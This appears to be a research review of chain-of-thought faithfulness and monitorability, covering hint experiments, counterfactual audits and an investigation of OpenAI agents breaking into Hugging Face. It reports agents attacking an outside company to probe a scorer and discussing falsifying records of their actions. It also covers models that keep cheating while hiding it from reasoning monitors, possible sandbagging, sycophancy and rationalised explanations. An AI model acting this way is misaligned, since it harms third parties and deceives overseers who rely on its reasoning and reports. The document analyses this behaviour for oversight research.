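| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted sentences changed most of the lists, so the written reasoning affected the answers. When asked to explain the change, the models mostly gave another reason, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had created the real cause themselves, as Johansson and colleagues did by swapping photographs.

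The disclosure rates may be too low for DeepSeek-R1. The model still listed the expected item in 44% of cases after the researchers inserted a plausible reason for leaving it out, and the paper is unclear about whether they asked why the item was missing even in those cases. If they did, the model disclosed the reason in about 63% of the cases where it left the item out, rather than 35%. For hostile reasons, the same correction raises the rate only from 5% to 7%. The researchers also counted a reply as disclosure only if the model restated the inserted reason and presented it as its own.

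A model that doesn't repeat "I hate humans" might be right that this isn't its attitude, but the alternative explanation it gives for leaving out Einstein is wrong. Developers train models to avoid hateful language, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of reason. The experiment can't show how models explain answers that follow from reasoning they wrote without interference.

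### Omission and falsehood

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug partly because of a patient's symptoms and partly because a colleague recommended it, but her notes mention only the symptoms. The notes are incomplete but not false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments confuse incompleteness with falsehood. A language model's computation is spread across many parts that work at once, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. An account that omits a hint may therefore be compressed rather than inaccurate.

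They first repeated the hint experiment with three small models and three sets of questions. In every combination, the model failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases where it had changed the answer. They then tested the same chains of thought in other ways.

One test replaced a model's whole chain of reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would mean the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for up to 72% with one type of hint in the larger models tested. Another test trained a model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked for the same change. In one small model, at least half of the chains that could be tested contained a step that affected the answer in this way. These results show that reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits a hint, but they don't show that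 the reasoning is an accurate account, since a misleading argument can affect the answer too.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They generated 128 chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one chain in a group of k would mention it. If each chain has the same independent chance p of doing so, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the professor hint, at least one of gemma-3-4b-it's 16 chains mentioned the hint for almost 90% of questions. The paper takes this as a sign that tight token limits cause much of the omission. But the extra tokens went to more chains rather than longer ones. If the chance that a single chain mentions the hint is the same for every question, a chance of only 13% is enough to reach about 90% in 16 attempts. Someone who read a single chain, as users normally do, would then find no mention of the hint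 87% of the time.

With the other small models, the figure for the professor hint stayed below 50%. For two subtler hints, in metadata and in marks beside the suggested answer, extra attempts made little difference in any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this contrast separates compression, which more attempts can overcome, from real unfaithfulness. The formula doesn't support this, because it rises with k whenever p lies between 0 and 1, though slowly when p is tiny. If p were 0.1%, 16 attempts would give only a 1.6% chance of a mention. The curves show that models mention some hints more often than others, but not why they leave any of them out.

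The researchers' best evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect a model's answer. The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when they add the hint to the prompt but keep the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change when they leave out the hint but substitute the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. For example, if the hint alone raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If the new reasoning alone raises it from 10% to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points.

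For the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a set of marks beside an option. The pattern was less uniform in larger models. In Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

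An unmentioned hint can therefore act through the written reasoning. But we would also expect this if the reasoning were a rationalisation. A model may write an argument for C because the professor chose C, and then answer C because of the argument. A reader can follow the argument to C, but she can't see why the model argued for C instead of A.

The exact figures in the paper are uncertain because another language model was used to classify which chains mentioned the hint. When this model was checked against the researchers' own annotations, only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and forgotten steps on chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

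Their reply shows that leaving the hint out of the stated reasoning doesn't prove the reasoning false or useless. It is weaker as a defense of the reasoning as an explanation. Compression could excuse leaving out a minor factor, but the hint experiment keeps only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. For a reader who wants to know why the model chose C, the hint is the most important thing to include.

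Part of the dispute is about the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues set four conditions for it: each step must matter, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must be sound, and it must include every causally important factor. A chain that leaves out a decisive hint fails the last condition by definition, even if everything it includes is accurate. In a one-sentence reply to Zaman and Srivastava, they accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but hold that any notable amount of it is dangerous. Both sides can agree that such a chain is incomplete, and that a reader shouldn't assume a factor had no influence because the model didn't mention it.

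### When the answer depends on the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's written reasoning determines its answer and found that this varies with the task's difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with at least three steps of reasoning. They altered one step, for example by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the model then gave a wrong answer, the altered step had probably influenced it, but if the model still reached the right answer, that step had not determined the outcome.

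| Model | School maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The table gives the percentage of altered chains that ended in a wrong answer. Gemma almost always solved the school maths problems despite the altered step, so its answers there mostly didn't depend on its written steps. On hard reasoning problems, it followed the altered step much more often.

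The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers altered numbers in the maths problems and arguments in the others. As a check, they also altered arguments in the maths problems, and only 6.5% of Gemma's answers went wrong, compared with 64.5% when they altered numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic. The knowledge questions give cleaner evidence, because they all had the same format and received the same kinds of alteration. On these, Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

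The figure for hard reasoning is probably too high. On a random sample, human annotators put it at 24%, compared with 44% from the study's own labels. The annotators' figure for hard reasoning is still higher than their figures for general knowledge (15%) and school maths (0%), so the three categories stay in the same order.

The DeepSeek model, which was trained specifically for reasoning, was misled much less often overall. Jia and Mu think this training made it better at checking its own steps. They also treat its results as an exception to the pattern, because it was misled more often in school maths than in general knowledge. But it had answered only 38.5% of the maths questions correctly to begin with, compared with 52.4% of the knowledge questions. Maths was harder for this model, so the result fits their claim that what matters is how difficult a subject is for the particular model.

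All three models are small, with seven to nine billion parameters. If the pattern holds for larger ones, a capable model will depend less on its written reasoning to answer the multiple-choice questions that most hint experiments use. Those experiments may therefore understate how much its reasoning would mention on problems that are difficult for it.

A chain of thought can reflect a model's computation without controlling the result, just as a barometer helps to predict storms without causing them. Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they conclude that reasoning which doesn't drive the answer "carries no signal" for someone monitoring the model. They acknowledge elsewhere that their method can't rule out that the text reflects the computation, because it tests only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it matches what happened inside the model.

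### Whether the information passes through the text

Hint experiments need a new hint for each influence that researchers want to test. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, looked for measures that would work on any task. They ask whether the information that determines the answer passes through the written reasoning or takes a shortcut straight from the prompt. With P for the prompt, R for the reasoning and A for the answer, they set three requirements:

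- Sufficiency: H(A|R) is low, so someone who knows the reasoning can predict the answer.
- Completeness: I(P;A|R) is close to zero, so the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer to someone who already has the reasoning.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The reasoning Gemma wrote for school maths problems was often sufficient for a reader to find the answer but not necessary for Gemma, which usually reached the answer even when a step was wrong. Necessary reasoning can also be incomplete, as when an answer depends on both a written calculation and a number in the prompt that the model never wrote down.

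These requirements are less demanding than they look. By definition,

I(P;A|R) = H(A|R) − H(A|P,R)

Entropy of this kind can't be negative, so I(P;A|R) is at most H(A|R). Suppose a model always ends its reasoning by stating an answer, such as "so the answer is C", and then gives that answer. H(A|R) and I(P;A|R) are then both zero, so the reasoning is sufficient and complete, even if the model chose C because of a professor it never mentioned. The reasoning is also necessary if the model would have answered differently after different reasoning.

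For a reader who wants to know why the model chose C, the relevant quantity is H(S|R), the uncertainty about the operative reason S that remains after reading the reasoning R. Suppose the model writes the same argument for C whether it knew the answer or followed the professor, and the two happen equally often. The reader can then predict the answer with certainty but still has one bit of uncertainty about why the model chose it.

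Jia and colleagues checked their measures by comparing two models on cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The measures based on entropy and on the answer's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt or reasoning also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but one measure of necessity put the models in the wrong order. The check is only weak support for the measures, because a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time. The researchers also report that discouraging the direct route during training made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning.

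### Faithfulness, completeness and monitorability

An invented case shows how some of the three qualities can be present without the others. A user asks a model which of two novels deserves a prize and mentions that her sister wrote one of them. The model picks the sister's novel. Researchers vary the prompt and establish that the novel's tighter plot and the mention of the sister produced this choice, and that the model would have picked the other novel without either one.

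Suppose the model writes that the tighter plot counted in the novel's favour. This explanation is faithful in that the plot did count, but it is incomplete, and it doesn't help an observer predict when the model will favour a relative.

If the model instead writes that it considered both the plot and the sister, and that the sister made no difference, its account is complete because it includes every factor, but unfaithful because it is wrong about one of them. Some of the cases with the professor hint may be like this, since nearly all the chains mentioned the professor but the judge found that only 54% relied on him. If the model also writes that the sister made no difference when this is true, the observer still can't use the statement to predict favouritism.

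Now suppose the model praises a relative's book for its emotional honesty whenever it is about to favour that book, although emotional honesty has no effect on its choices. The explanation is neither faithful nor complete, but the reasoning is monitorable for this behaviour because an observer who has noticed the habit can predict the favouritism. Similarly, a reader could guess the opinion of the critic who wrote "It was not bad" mainly about books she disliked.

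Barez and colleagues accept that monitoring can work without full faithfulness, as long as the reasoning contains some sign of what the model is about to do. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that chains of thought could reveal when AI agents were cheating on their tasks. Baker and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to the monitor, some models kept cheating but no longer showed it in their reasoning. Reasoning that helps predict a model's behavior now may therefore stop doing so after further training.

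## What other evidence can add when evaluating AI systems

Researchers can study a language model in ways they cannot study a human reviewer, by asking it the same question again with one detail changed, collecting thousands of its choices, examining its internal activity, and retraining it to describe itself better. Each method can correct or add to the model's stated reasoning, but each depends on assumptions that need checking.

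### Changing one detail

Suppose a company has a model rank 100 pairs of job candidates, and the model's explanations cite only the candidates' experience. An auditor swaps the names of the two universities in each pair, changes nothing else and reruns the model, and the ranking reverses in 30 pairs.

She can't yet conclude that the universities decided 30 rankings. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some close rankings would reverse even if she ran the original applications twice, and she needs to know how many. If 8 of the 100 reverse when nothing has changed, the swap produced about 22 more reversals than chance would. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 12 to 32, treating the two sets of results as independent samples. If 25 reverse when nothing has changed, the remaining difference of 5 could easily be due to chance.

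Even with the randomness turned off, an irrelevant edit can change a close decision. In Young's experiment, reordering the options alone moved about 3% of answers to the target. A better comparison would therefore change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of each candidate's hobbies.

The direction of the reversals also helps. If the auditor originally assigned the universities at random, about half of the accidental reversals should favour the candidate who gained the more famous university. With 22 real effects and 8 accidents, she would expect about 26 of the 30 reversals to favour that candidate. She still wouldn't know which reversals were accidental. To learn about one pair, she would have to run each version many times. If the model prefers Anna nine times in ten with her own university and twice in ten with her rival's, the university matters in Anna's case.

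This would show that the model's explanations left out something that influenced its rankings, but not why it influenced them. The model may treat a famous university as a sign of ability, or it may have picked up recruiters' habits from its training text. The name might also change how it reads the rest of the application, for example by making a year as a research assistant there look more impressive. In that case the model was weighing experience, as it wrote, and the university affected how much the experience counted.

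Further changes can separate some of these explanations. The auditor could add that both candidates got the same score on a test of the skills the job requires. If the reversals stopped, that would suggest the model had been using the university to estimate ability. But recruiters may also care less about universities when they have test scores, so the reversals might also stop in a model that imitates recruiters. The auditor can't tell two motives apart if they would lead to the same choices under every change she makes.

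The universities may have mattered even in the 70 pairs whose rankings stayed the same, since the swap could have narrowed a candidate's lead without overturning it. The probability the model assigns to each candidate would be a more sensitive measure. Even if none of the 100 rankings had reversed, the true reversal rate among similar pairs could be as high as 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no reversals in 100 pairs about one time in 20.

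### Values and mistakes that produce the same choices

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's choices alone cannot settle what it values, even for an observer who already knows what it would do in every situation. An auditor therefore cannot determine a model's values just by collecting more of its choices.

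They describe an agent with two components. A reward function R gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skill and errors. The observer knows only the resulting behaviour, π, and must infer from it a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 5 and 8 to a company. A model whose goal is to choose the best candidate, and which never makes a mistake, will choose the third. A second model has the goal of choosing the worst candidate, so it scores the three at −3, −5 and −8, but it always mistakenly chooses the option with the lowest score. It will also choose the third. The two models make the same choice from any list of candidates, so testing them on longer lists or more lists won't distinguish them.

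The same trick works for any agent. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so whenever one explanation fits the behaviour, its opposite fits equally well.

Choosing the simpler explanation does little to distinguish an explanation from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning an explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. The result assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

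A preference for simplicity may even favour useless explanations, such as that the agent values nothing and just behaves as it does, or that it values, at each moment, exactly what it is about to do. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these two contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as possible. A sensible account of a person also has to include a great deal about her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for something, and a full account would have to include the reason the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible accounts are therefore longer, but they present this as a conjecture, and the result about opposites doesn't depend on it.

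A hiring model that chooses the best candidates could in principle want the worst ones and always mistake the best for the worst. Nobody would seriously suggest this, and it makes no difference to predicting the model's present choices. It would matter if the developer improved the model's reasoning, because a model that wanted the worst candidates and no longer made mistakes would start choosing them. A more realistic version of the problem arises when a model fails a test of a dangerous skill. The model may lack the skill or may have held back, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

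To infer an agent's values from its behaviour, an observer has to assume something about the agent's values or competence that behaviour cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Many researchers assume that an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones and that its errors are random, which rules out the perfectly mistaken agent. The regression that estimated the value of a shorter commute relied on such an assumption. Without it, we could not rule out that a woman who usually took the cheaper flat wanted to pay more rent and usually chose wrongly. Davidson's interpreter makes a similar assumption by taking a speaker to be largely rational.

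It is often wrong to assume that people's errors are purely random, because people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. An observer who expects only random errors may conclude that someone who keeps missing trains wants to miss them. Some researchers have instead specified particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the person's preferences, but the results depend on how well the specified biases match the person's actual ones.

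People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, presumably because they share many assumptions about what a sensible person would do. Those assumptions may not apply to a language model. If a mathematician gets a simple sum wrong, we might suspect she is joking, but a model can solve hard problems and still fail at some easy ones without any such purpose.

### Labels for internal activity

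Examining how an agent reaches a choice can sometimes distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. She may want Bob's money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the unlikely hand.

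If we could read the procedure Alice followed, we could tell whether she wanted to win or lose. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. But this helps only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really measures that. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote that label themselves. Brains and trained language models don't come with labels, so researchers have to supply them.

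Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in the hiring model that is stronger when an application mentions Oxford or Harvard, and they call it "prestige". The pattern might instead track how often a university's name appears in text, or how rich its students are. The researchers could test the pattern on universities where these differ, such as a small institute admired by specialists but little known to others. They would also need to weaken the pattern and see whether the rankings changed, because the model could represent prestige accurately without using it to rank applicants.

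*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching, a standard way to intervene in a model. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers then replace the activity at one point in the model with activity recorded while it read "Rome is the capital of". If the completion changes to "Italy", that point carries information that helps determine the answer.

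The label is still uncertain, because the information could be about the city or the country, or it could simply be the next word. The researchers could also ask which language people speak in Paris and make a similar replacement. If the answer became "Italian", they could rule out that the point carried only the word "Italy".

Internal evidence can also reveal something missing from the text, as it did in Kwon's study of people who wanted recognition for their work. Information in one part of a model may have little effect on what it writes, so the models were not necessarily hiding what they had inferred. Researchers can conclude little from finding no sign of a consideration unless they have shown that their method would have detected it.

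### Training models to give better accounts

Changed inputs can be used to train models as well as test them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added a cue, such as the user's opinion, to a question and also recorded the model's answer without the cue. A second model, the monitor, read the first model's reasoning for the question with the cue and predicted the first model's answer without it.

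If the monitor predicted correctly, the first model was trained on that reasoning. If not, the first model rewrote its reasoning to make the cue's influence explicit, and was trained on the new version once the monitor could predict correctly from it. Citing the cue as an influence when it had made no difference also misled the monitor, so the model couldn't succeed by citing it every time.

In one example, a woman who had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match her view. It still gave her the answer she wanted, but a reader could now see why.

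On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor at first detected 12% of the cases in which a cue of this kind had changed the answer. After training it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a cue changed an answer, and the monitor finds nothing, that chance would fall to 48% before training and to 12% afterwards, assuming a false-alarm rate of 3% in both cases.

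Instructions alone helped much less. Hase and Potts told another open model, Qwen3-235B, exactly how they would test its reasoning, among other prompts. To compare the results, they used a score that rewards detection and penalises false alarms:

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

On general-knowledge questions, training beat the best prompt by 25 points. Size alone didn't help. Before training, Qwen3-235B and a model with four billion parameters both scored 35% on cues kept out of the training set. After training, the larger model reached 70% and the smaller one 61%.

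The training carried over to new cues that favoured an answer, but it helped little with cues that counted against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against. Hase and Potts think this may be partly because models have difficulty with negation.

They also tried training on more general changes, such as asking which item is the least rather than the most of something. The monitor's accuracy improved by about two points, but on two of the four sets of questions this was because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative. Neither training on cues nor training on general changes improved performance on the other. A hiring model trained to mention users' opinions might therefore still fail to mention the universities.

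The reward depends on whether a reader can predict the model's answers, so it most directly improves monitorability. A model could learn to use certain wording reliably when a cue has influenced it, without that wording describing how the influence worked. Atkinson and colleagues raised the same possibility with their "correct confabulator", and better predictions alone can't rule it out.

Pres and colleagues argue more broadly for this kind of training. Developers usually train a model on one answer at a time, and each answer may look reasonable even if the model tells two users opposite things because the users hold opposite views. Pres and colleagues propose scoring related answers as a group and penalizing the model when they are inconsistent. These groups can include the model's descriptions of itself. If the model's reasoning implies that experience decided how it ranked candidates,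 researchers can change the candidates' experience and check whether the ranking changes accordingly.

This check would detect an irrelevant factor in a model's explanation, but the hiring model could still pass it. Its rankings may well change when the experience changes, even if its explanation omits the universities. Evaluators therefore also need to search for factors missing from the explanation.

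When a model's description of its behaviour doesn't match what it does, training can change either one. The hiring model's explanations imply that it ignores universities, so a developer could train it either to write that it considers them or to stop considering them. Pres and colleagues discuss both approaches and think that progress on one would help with the other. They are arguing for a research programme, so their paper doesn't show that training for consistency in general would work.

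They also discuss the objection that a model might become consistent by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict, which is why they would combine the new objective with ordinary training for helpfulness. Another objection is that consistency may make a model worse at tasks that require it to adapt to the situation. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, since a model can be consistent by always agreeing with its users. The perfectly mistaken agent adds another difficulty, because a correct account of its values and errors would fit its behaviour, but so would a false account that reversed both.

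### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that they had done so to steal the test's solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers.

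About 700 agents took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke with nine researchers.

Both the agents' words and their situation support METR's conclusion. Many had unintentionally been given tasks they could not complete in the required way. They had already found another way to work out the codes they were supposed to submit, so stolen answers would have been of little use. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the codes and reject any obtained improperly, and they had no way to get past that check.

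As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the codes. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, and assumed that the agents knew too, would have struggled to see how the attack could help them pass. Their behaviour makes sense as an attempt to pass only in light of their mistake, which their written reasoning revealed. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows only an agent's behaviour, has to assume this kind of information.

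Some evidence also suggests that the agents weren't writing their reasoning to mislead the scorer. Many discussed falsifying the record of their actions, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and one supposed that its thoughts might not be recorded. Even a candid account, however, can leave out things that influenced the model.

The agents' later behavior is weaker evidence. One leading agent had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of time. Activity in the attack fell as the attack failed to produce useful information about the scorer, but many of the agents' runs also ended at about the same time.

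Even if the main purpose of the attack was to learn about the scorer, the hundreds of agents that joined may not all have done so mainly for that reason. METR found that they joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether this explained their behaviour.

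The investigators acknowledged that they relied on AI for much of the analysis because the transcripts were too long to read. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that made up about 5% of the attackers. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR couldn't rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of commands, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments.

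OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so METR couldn't question it or run it again. A useful changed-input test would have been to tell new copies of the model how the scoring really worked and check whether they still tried to attack anything. Without such a test, the conclusion rests on what the agents wrote and did on one occasion.

METR's evidence is good on what the agents as a group were trying to find out, but much weaker on why they would go so far to pass a test, or whether they would do so in other circumstances. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the published report. METR has separately called for investigations that cover how such behaviour arises. According to The Decoder, these would examine which "motives" drove an incident and how training and deployment produced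 them.

### The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read models' reasoning while the models work, to catch bad behaviour early. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI credits this monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. The company also said it would deploy its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with additional chain-of-thought monitoring.

Astra's reasoning is a poorer source for this purpose than earlier models' reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the September 2026 model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. Astra also did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths.

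In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It bases this largely on evaluations in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Such tests show how well a model can hide its reasoning when asked, but not how often it would do so unasked. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit Jia and Mu's finding that models depend less on their written steps when a problem is easy for them.

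A related measure, controllability, is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. The news site Forkast reports that it rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A model that can control its reasoning more easily can also keep more out of it, though Forkast presents the rise as an improvement.

In its alignment evaluations, OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security rules less readily than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can behave better and still be harder to monitor. How reassuring the result is depends on how OpenAI detected violations. If evaluators checked the model's actions directly, less readable reasoning wouldn't affect the count. If they relied on monitors that read its reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could come from violations the monitors missed.

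### Matching claims to evidence

An evaluator who has found an unstated influence needs further evidence to describe it as an intention, and different evidence to expect it in every setting.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A factor mattered | Change only that factor, and compare the results with repeated runs and irrelevant edits | Why it mattered |
| A factor did not matter | Many varied cases and a measure sensitive enough to detect any effect large enough to be important | Smaller effects, and effects in untested cases |
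| The model intended X | Situations in which X and rival aims would lead to different actions, with evidence of what the model believed and a defensible assumption about its competence; any internal evidence needs tested labels | Rival aims that would have produced the same results |
| The model will behave this way elsewhere | Tests in the new setting or a representative range of settings, repeated after further training | Behaviour in conditions unlike those tested |
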